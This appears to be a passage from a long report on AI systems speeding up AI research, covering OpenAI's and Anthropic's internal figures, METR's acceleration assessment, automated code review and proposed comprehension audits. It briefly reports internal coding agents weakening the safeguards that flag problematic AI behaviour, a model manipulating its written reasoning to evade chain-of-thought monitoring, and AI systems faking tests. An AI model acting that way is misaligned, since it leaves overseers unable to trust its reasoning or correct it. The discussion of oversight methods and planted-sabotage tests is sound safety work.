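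Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Some experiments with Astra-class models, the most advanced group, continued, but most of the chips assigned to them were used to test safety and security improvements.

A second restriction had a very different effect. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence of its hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

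For every 100 chips that Astra-class models had been using, about 59 became free, and other models took about 50 of those. Based on the percentages, the other models were already using about 290. Total use fell from about 390 chips to 381, or only a little over 2%.

People could stop the training of a particular model, but this did little to reduce training overall, because compute is valuable and researchers quickly found other uses for it. OpenAI suggests that debates about slowing AI progress should consider what happens to the chips that a restriction frees. A company that wanted to slow all its training would have to limit total compute or restrict all its models.

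OpenAI estimates that its staff's contributions to safety and alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, grew by 77% between January and September. This was the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributes it to new hires, staff who moved from other work and the aftermath of the July failure. The estimate is a rough measure of where people put their effort, but it suggests that oversight needed more human labour as agents took on more of the research.

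Some of that labour goes into watching the agents that help run the company. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards that flag problematic AI behaviour. EURISKO's rules could likewise change the safeguards in their own program.

### From research intern to automated researcher

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of having an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it has met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

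Agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone in October, and they presumably do worse on tasks that take days. So when OpenAI's intern does such work "under human direction", a person has to define the task and step in when needed. The system is far from being able to work unattended for a week.

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In Epoch's terms, people still handle the Decide phase and some of the judgement in the Analyse phase, while agents have taken on the most work in the Build and Run phases. These decisions probably take far fewer hours than coding, but they determine what all the agents work on.

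By Kahn's account, the automated researcher would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human help or supervision. OpenAI still intends it to work under human supervision and says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the main challenge of automating AI research is to do it "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

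Pachocki also expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress. OpenAI and other companies rely heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works. Pachocki warns that this is becoming less dependable, because models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. If so, supervising the automated researcher will require new methods, which OpenAI hopes its agents will help invent.

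## Anthropic: how far AI assistance has sped up AI development

OpenAI's figures measure how much work its agents do, not whether that work makes its models improve faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published similar figures. It also let METR, which tested agents on the speedrun, look through its internal data for signs that Claude was improving faster than before.

### Eight times as much code per person

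By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Compared with 2021–2024, contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per person per day in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and about eight times as much in the second.

The eightfold rise is an average, so a few people running many agents could account for much of it, though Tom's Hardware presents it as the experience of a typical engineer. The outlet also points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that counting lines favours quantity over quality, and calls eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". But the extra code isn't all routine. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude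 succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic also put the share of its research work led by AI at 26% in August 2026. This is short of full automation, because a person may still set the goal of a project that AI leads and judge its results, so Anthropic could not necessarily do that 26% without people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast that the writer Benjamin Todd made by extrapolating Anthropic's data. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and to come close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

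### What the extra code implies for research

Besides writing code, researchers read, think, plan experiments and talk to colleagues. If AI speeds up only the coding, the other work becomes the bottleneck. In July 2026, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to calculate how much more research Anthropic's staff were getting done with AI, which he measured as "researcher uplift". An uplift of 3 means that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything three times as fast.

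Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. Research output is then the square root of the product of code output and other output. Producing eight times as much code with the same amount of other work multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.83.

A lower elasticity should make the bottleneck worse if people keep dividing their time as before. In the harmonic-mean formula from the first section, where the elasticity is 0.5, raising one input to 8 while the other stays at 1 increases output to only 1.78. But Kwa lets people move their hours to whatever limits them. He calculates that at an elasticity of 0.5 they would cut coding from 50% of their time to 17% and spend the other 83% on the rest of the job, producing 1.66 times as much of it. Output is then 2 / (1/8 + 1/1.66) = 2.75, almost the same as at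 the higher elasticity.

| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes because every row has to produce the eightfold rise that Anthropic reported. If code and other work are poor substitutes, people would write that much code only if coding had become extremely quick, which would free a lot of time. If they are good substitutes, people spend most of their day coding, so a smaller speedup produces the same rise.

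Kwa also argues that the eightfold rise is evidence about the elasticity. If the elasticity were 0, each unit of code would be useless without a matching unit of other work. Researchers who spent no time coding could then do twice as much other work, so they could use only twice as much code. He thinks it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend less than 17% of their time coding, and if they spend at least that much, the elasticity would be 0.5 or more.

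This argument assumes that people write only code worth the time it takes. Kwa lists code they might have done without, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, or a complete second version of its statistics for a single check. He also says AI may speed up routine code much more than code where mistakes are serious. That lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and he settles on about 2.5.

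Colleagues at METR disagreed about how far to trust lines of code as a metric. Nate Rush objected that if AI takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same job, and roughly half the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. By the square-root rule, researchers would then get only about 1.6 times as much done. Other readers replied that much of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers but don't advance research. One added that Kwa infers from how people spend their time that more code must be worth having, but someone who doubts this could infer instead that they are spending their time badly.

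There is some evidence that AI makes code wordier. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this leaves 4.4 times the code and puts Kwa's estimate at about 2. He doubts that wordiness explains much more, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output has more than tripled since. The trial also gives reason to doubt people's judgement of their own time. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

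### Faster researchers need more chips

Even a correct estimate of researcher uplift would overstate how much faster research goes, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, Kwa's figure of 2.83 for researcher uplift would make research only 1.77 times as fast. Research would go twice as fast only if researchers did everything 3.5 times as fast.

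This helps explain Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. The company said AI had helped more with carrying out engineering work than with research judgement, which fits what OpenAI's researchers said about their agents. But in a survey the month before, the median member of Anthropic's staff reported getting four times as much done with AI. By Greenblatt's formula, if staff really were getting four times as much done, research would move more than twice as fast (4^0.55 = 2.14). If the formula is right, the survey result and the company's statement can't both be correct.

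According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the fourfold figure would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and instead having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR (2026), which ran its own survey, says that respondents find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately, but that surveys are a cheap way to study things that would otherwise be impractical to study.

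### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Measuring the models avoids guesses about lines of code and hours. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time jobs worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and that Anthropic invited it in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

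METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Claude's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under reasonable changes to the analysis. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

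METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. A gain that used to take twelve months would take six at twice the old rate, about nine at 1.3 times and four at 3 times.

Unreleased models account for part of the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see the old trend continuing except for a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's estimate from shortly before, which excluded the latest internal models, was about 1.7.

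METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the central finding but says it is unclear how far that finding extends to messier work. Salvaggio's warning about progress on checkable problems applies here too. The rate on this index can double even if progress in choosing research problems is much slower.

### Was it AI or more computing power?

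A company's models could also improve faster because it trains them on more chips. Steady growth in training compute was already part of the old trend, so to explain the change, that growth would have had to speed up after October 2025. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures for the compute used in each kind of training, and Lorica reports that METR is confident faster compute growth does not explain the acceleration.

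METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress now runs at 1.9 times the old rate, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and other causes supply 0.18. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other factors also contributed to the pickup in late 2025. The code figures also suggest this. At 2.5 times the old code output per person, Kwa's square-root rule gives a researcher uplift of 1.6, which Greenblatt's formula converts to research only 1.3 times as fast, so AI coding help alone was probably too weak at that point to double the rate of progress.

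Companies use chips both to train models and to test ideas for the next ones, and METR's argument about training compute doesn't show how much the experiments contributed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting those chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

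Greenblatt's formula shows how this could happen. If labour and research compute both rise to twice their old trend, research goes twice as fast. Labour alone would have made it 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), which is a bit less than half of the gain. AI could still have caused the whole increase if Anthropic bought the extra chips to keep up with its faster researchers. But the split between labour and compute matters to anyone who wants to slow the process, and Tadepalli concludes that the result favours rules that restrict compute for research.

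The question also affects how much faster Anthropic's researchers must now be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training compute kept growing as before, better methods would have to contribute three units a year to raise the total from two to four. If finding better methods depends equally on labour and experiments, tripling that contribution with no extra chips takes nine times the labour (√9 = 3).

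Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts it at perhaps 10 by now. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, calls the estimate very uncertain.

An uplift of 10 is hard to reconcile with Kwa's 2.5 from a few months earlier. AI may have improved a lot over the summer, or helped with much more than code, but Tadepalli's point could explain most of the difference without either. If compute for experiments also tripled relative to its old trend, labour would need to rise only threefold, because √(3 × 3) is also 3. Anthropic's researchers could then be working about three times as fast, with AI and the extra compute together doubling the rate of progress.

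### No bottleneck in sight, and little for readers to check

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Chips for experiments, agents' weak research judgement and the time people need to review code, among other things, could plausibly become bottlenecks, though not soon if METR is right. But by Amdahl's rule a slow step can go unnoticed until the others speed up, so seeing no bottleneck at twice the old pace is weaker evidence about five times that pace.

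Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't follow METR's reasoning on this point. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, though METR could say when it had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

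That reason is believable, since data on which training methods work would help competitors. Without that data, outsiders can see that a benchmark index rose faster, but they have to take METR's word for most of the rest. They can't check the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, which Cotra says Anthropic also redacted. Lorica notes that METR itself could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

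Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything might therefore have given readers more to argue about without settling the size of the effect.

### A warning threshold at twice the old pace

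Anthropic has promised to watch for this kind of acceleration, because AI could develop faster than the safeguards for it. Its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

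METR has reviewed two reports in which Anthropic assessed these risks. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models would cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. It objected that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and that earlier METR research had shown people judge such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

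METR also objected to Anthropic's question, which was whether AI could automate research entirely, because AI could speed research up dangerously long before that. METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating a whole field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case drew heavily on material outsiders could not see, such as internal tests of research skill.

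By the August report, which covered the period to 15 July, the debate had moved from full automation to whether AI had sped up research by a factor of 2. Anthropic still rated the risk as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company held this view with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished new models from one another. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

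Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

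METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra believes the company has already met it.

The evidence is too rough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from 2, since METR itself would accept anything from 1.3 to 3. The answer also depends on how one reads the condition about AI. If AI must produce the whole doubling by itself, METR's central figures fall short, at 1.72. If it only has to be the main cause of a doubling, they come very close. A company that waits for proof that it has passed 2 could be well beyond it by the time it has that proof, so an early warning would be more useful if it came while the estimate was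 still uncertain.

### Whether the doubling will double again

Mowshowitz finds METR's assessment alarming. He says full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation. The finding didn't surprise him, since people inside the companies had been warning of it for some time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry on 12 September to slow its work on capabilities, while METR was still examining the company. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. He also notes that some well-informed forecasters had expected a much smaller speedup, including Greenblatt, who had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

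The extrapolation requires the rate to keep rising, which in the simple growth formula means an r above 1. A single doubling of the pace can't show this, because a one-off change in methods can have the same effect. Such a change can explain a recent acceleration without AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI found that three of four public measures of AI capability sped up at about the time companies began building reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Scores for these models rose about two to three times as fast as scores for other models.

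But besides the benchmark trend, sceptics have to explain why code output per person more than tripled in two quarters, and why METR, after seeing the hidden evidence, still credits AI with most of the current acceleration. The next year of scores should help to show which reading is right. If Anthropic has moved to a new but steady pace, the year to October 2027 will see about as much progress as two years at the old rate. If AI speeds up its own development enough for the pace to double again, the pace will be four times the old rate by the end of that year.

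## Checking the machines' work: code review, automated reviewers and tests of human understanding

Anthropic's staff merge several times as much code per person as they did before Claude wrote most of it, and all of that code needs checking. Software companies usually rely on code review, in which a second engineer reads each proposed change before it joins the shared code. At some companies, machines now do most of this reading.

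### From reading every line to handling exceptions

Code review used to keep up because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls this a happy accident that ended when agents sped up the writing of code without helping people read it any faster. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person at Meta roughly doubled in length in a year, while each developer submitted 51% more changes. Each developer therefore produced about three times as much code, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes the same bottleneck in a team at Google.

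Anthropic responded by putting an AI reviewer on nearly every change. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings for false alarms and rank the rest by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, the reviewer found an average of 7.5 issues. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong, though that figure doesn't measure how many bugs it missed. Customers pay $15–25 for an average review, the price of six to ten minutes of a person's time at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

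In March 2026 the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still required a person to approve every change, but by October it had dropped that rule. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the steps a change now goes through. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent that did not write the code reviews it. After the change is submitted, it has to pass more tests, an AI review and a separate security review. A program then rates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Anthropic's own employees use the new version first, and the team can quickly switch off a faulty feature.

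Changes to some parts of the code, including billing and the program that installs updates, must always involve a person, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process. For most other changes, the team aims to involve at most one person, who can be the author. A change can therefore meet the goal even if no independent person has read it.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was at the third step of AI adoption, where people manage by exception, and was pushing towards the fourth. At the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people set the overall intent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team already says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code.

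### What automated reviewers catch

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer against past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users. All of these bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so that third would have been in addition to the bugs people were already catching.

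But Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it examined or what counted as catching a bug. Someone who already knows what went wrong can easily recognise the comment that would have prevented it, while an engineer who saw that comment among seven others might have ignored it. The sample also contains only bugs that people missed, so it can't show how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss. A company would need to know that before removing people from the process.

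The Claude Code team's record is more relevant, because the team did cut back on human review. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes in total. The share could also have fallen because agents submitted more small, routine changes. Wang uses the share of undone changes and the rate of incidents to limit how far to cut human review, since a rise in either would mean that people were spending the saved time fixing bad code. Both measures count only faults that somebody has noticed.

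Meta's system, RADAR, also approves changes without a person. A model first estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify, compared with the safest 50% of those from approved AI tools with a clean record. An AI reviewer must then conclude, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, that the change does only safe things, such as deleting unused code. RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes by May 2026. These changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers undid them a third as often.

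RADAR was bound to look good in this comparison because it handles only low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents. The other 90% would then have an incident rate 13.5 times lower than the riskiest 10%, even if nobody reviewed any changes. RADAR is good evidence that machines can handle the easy changes and leave people more time for the rest, but much weaker evidence that machines can review difficult changes as well as people do.

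### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, and Claude also wrote about 90% of the code. This matters because adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer catches a third of the serious bugs, three reviewers will together catch about 70% (1 − (2/3)³) if their mistakes are unrelated, but only a third if they all miss the same bugs.

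paddo has models from other companies review code that Claude has already reviewed. Over five weeks in September and October 2026, 51 of these second reviews covered a change that Claude had checked. Of these, 45 found at least one real bug and 29 found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let one user read another user's files.

These numbers are rough, as paddo admits. A single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs, and some of the code was added after Claude's review. Claude also decided which findings were real. A second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, so it isn't clear from the logs alone that a different model was needed.

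In a smaller but more direct test by paddo, Claude Opus attempted the same coding task four times and failed the same two tests each time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another task, no model from any company passed. Using several models therefore removes some shared errors, but not all. It also adds work, because about a quarter of the second reviewers' findings were wrong and someone or something had to check them. Reviewers can also keep finding faults in each other's fixes. One change at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of review in a night, so the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

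### People comment less on each line

Anthropic and Meta chose which of their figures to publish, but anyone can study reviews of open-source code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 code collections on GitHub. Of these, 1,278 belonged to 179 prominent AI developers and 857 were AI projects at 45 larger organisations. The paper compared January–March 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025–June 2026.

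They measured the share of merged changes that a person other than the author had reviewed. They also counted people's comments per 1,000 lines of code in the reviewed changes. They separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, and they take these accounts to belong to people using automated tools.

| Source of the change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
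|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People still review most changes from ordinary accounts, but they write less than half as many comments per line. The difference between the first two rows is less informative because many AI tools leave no trace in the code, so the first row must include some AI-written changes.

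High-volume accounts get much less attention from reviewers, and their share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. But the researchers identified these accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether they used AI. The share of these accounts' changes that people reviewed fell from 49% to 20%, partly because some projects joined the data later. Among projects active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these changes in June 2026, although they wrote only about 0.4 comments per 1,000 lines.

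Longer changes explain much of the drop in comments per line of code. The published figures imply that the average reviewed change from an ordinary account grew from about 370 lines to about 600 when no AI was detected and about 770 when it was. Comments per change fell only from about 1.5 to 1.1, whether or not AI was detected. Automated reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people used to point out. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, but they warn that such counts cannot show whether anyone understands the code.

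### An oral examination for the people responsible

In 2024 a group of scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety said that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means little if the person giving it doesn't understand the change. They propose that AI companies let independent auditors test this understanding in what they call comprehension audits:

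1. The auditors choose a piece of research work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that merges more code with fewer comments.
2. They study the code, results and records without telling the team.
3. They call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI tools to find and display things, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.
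4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. At least one person must be able to answer each question about the design, the code and the process. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.
5. After a fail, the team stops developing that work, and the company halts the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use. The halt ends when the team has shown the auditors that it now understands the work. A unit that keeps failing loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

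Teams can appeal, but the halt stays in force until a review board decides. Work also pauses if the meeting doesn't happen in time.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a fail with an invented team that has built a program to train many versions of a model, score them and pass the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditors ask to see where it does this, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody can say whether one ever has. The program had passed all its automated tests, and someone had reviewed every change.

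### How many audits it takes

If a share f of all the work would fail an audit, then n random audits have a probability of 1 − (1 − f)^n of finding at least one failure. This gives the following numbers of audits:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

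A company could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with 17 audits a quarter. But 17 passes wouldn't rule out a less widespread loss. If 5% of teams would fail an audit, there would still be a 42% chance that all 17 audited teams passed (0.95^17 = 0.42).

The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and the company would need 35 audits for the same 99% chance. Random audits are also a poor way to catch a single dangerous change. If a company completed 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and audited 17, each would have a 1.7% chance of being selected. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to use warning signs as well.

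They estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, plus about 150 hours of the company's time. Once the auditors know the company, each audit would take them about 40 hours, so 90 audits a quarter would occupy about seven auditors. Seven auditors would be cheap for a company whose researchers each use thousands of dollars of AI a day, but few outsiders have the necessary expertise. A failed audit could also delay a major release, which would cost far more than the audit.

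Because a failed audit can stop a release, companies have a reason to game the process. A team might study its own code just before the meeting, or get answers from an AI system during it. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and the auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it. Individuals aren't punished for a failed audit, so they have less reason to hide what they don't know. But managers still want the release to go ahead, and auditors who depend on the company for access or income may hesitate to stop it. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be government-mandated audits by auditors the company doesn't choose. No company has yet tried comprehension audits.

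### Whether understanding a change prevents harm

People who don't understand a piece of code are less likely to notice that an AI system has faked a test or misread an instruction. Bodkin and colleagues also cite older research showing that projects with more participation in code review had fewer defects after release. In an experiment they cite, people checked automated systems more carefully when they felt accountable for the result, so the possibility of an audit might improve oversight even for work that nobody audits.

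But understanding is often not enough. Engineers whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world wrote the code behind the claude.ai incidents, and they presumably understood most of it. An audit can also pass flawed work. In a second invented case, an engineer gets an odd test result, repeats the test, discards the first result and can't justify that. The team passes the audit because the engineer understands the problem and can discuss it, and the auditors recommend more rigour but don't stop the release.

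Human understanding probably matters most when something unexpected happens. One Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An automated reviewer can make such days rarer, but it doesn't prepare people for them. Low rates of reverted changes and incidents can therefore hide a decline in people's understanding, because they mostly reflect days when things go well.

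AI help may also stop people from acquiring this understanding. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, ran randomised experiments in which developers learned to use a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Access to AI left the developers worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, all of which reviewers need to do, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. The experiments tested people who were learning something new, so experienced engineers may lose less when they delegate familiar work. But today's learners would have to review the machines' code in a few years, and Bainbridge's warning about plant operators who lose practice would then extend to reviewers who never had any.

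Besides using comprehension audits to test what people know, a company can test directly whether its oversight catches problems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed two such measures in 2026. In the first, the company instructs an AI system to undermine the company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its normal monitoring detects this. In the second, the company reviews known defects and records how serious each one was, how long it took to find, and how much people and machines had reviewed the code. Anthropic's review of its past incidents was a simple version of the second measure.

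Bodkin and colleagues object that neither measure specifies when a company should stop. They add that the second gives a warning only after the damage has occurred, and that the first mostly tests automated monitoring. This last point seems to me less of a weakness than they suggest.

If machines do most of the monitoring, a company needs to know how often they catch sabotage, and it can test this by planting some. If the machines caught 15 of 20 planted attempts, the company would know that they miss about a quarter of attempts like those, though real sabotage might look different.

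### Who designs the checks

People still write most of the rules that automated reviewers follow. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, a guide for its customers, has a team's technical lead write down what the AI reviewer should look for, which faults count as important and what to skip. The lead also decides when a person must approve. At Meta, each part of the company sets its own limit on risk. RADAR won't approve changes from AI tools with "test" in their names, so that a person reviews any change a machine makes to the tests.

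Machines could take over some of this design work too. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the score goes up. A search program like AlphaEvolve could in principle use that score to improve the reviewer. Competition may encourage this, since automated review is now a product. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of reviewing agents, in November 2026. But a score based on past incidents reflects only how well a reviewer catches the kinds of failure that have already happened, so someone still has to think of other kinds.

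In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude researched oversight itself, specifically whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model got 60% of answers right and the strong one could reach 80%, a method that reached 70% would have closed half the gap.

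People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Nine Claude agents then proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings in a common forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week, and might have closed more with more time. If they worked a combined 80 hours, their labour would have cost $12,000 at METR's rate, so the agents closed about four times as much of the gap at one and a half times the cost.

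Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it releases. This is a serious limitation, because those are the models that need supervising. The experiment still shows that agents can invent and test oversight methods, not just tune an existing reviewer, when people supply the question and a way to score the answers.

A method that Claude designs for supervising later versions of Claude could also share their blind spots. The April experiment offered some protection against this, because people had correct answers to compare the results with. When a model can do things its supervisors can't, which is the situation the method is meant for, nobody may have those answers, so a shared error could go unnoticed.

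## Repairing failures: the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 and the backlog of AI-found flaws

Some faults get past every check, and someone has to fix them in a system already in use. In October 2025, two of the programs that ran part of Amazon's cloud disabled that part and couldn't restore it, so engineers had to. A year later, AI models were finding flaws in software much faster than its owners could fix them.

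### How two programs emptied an address record

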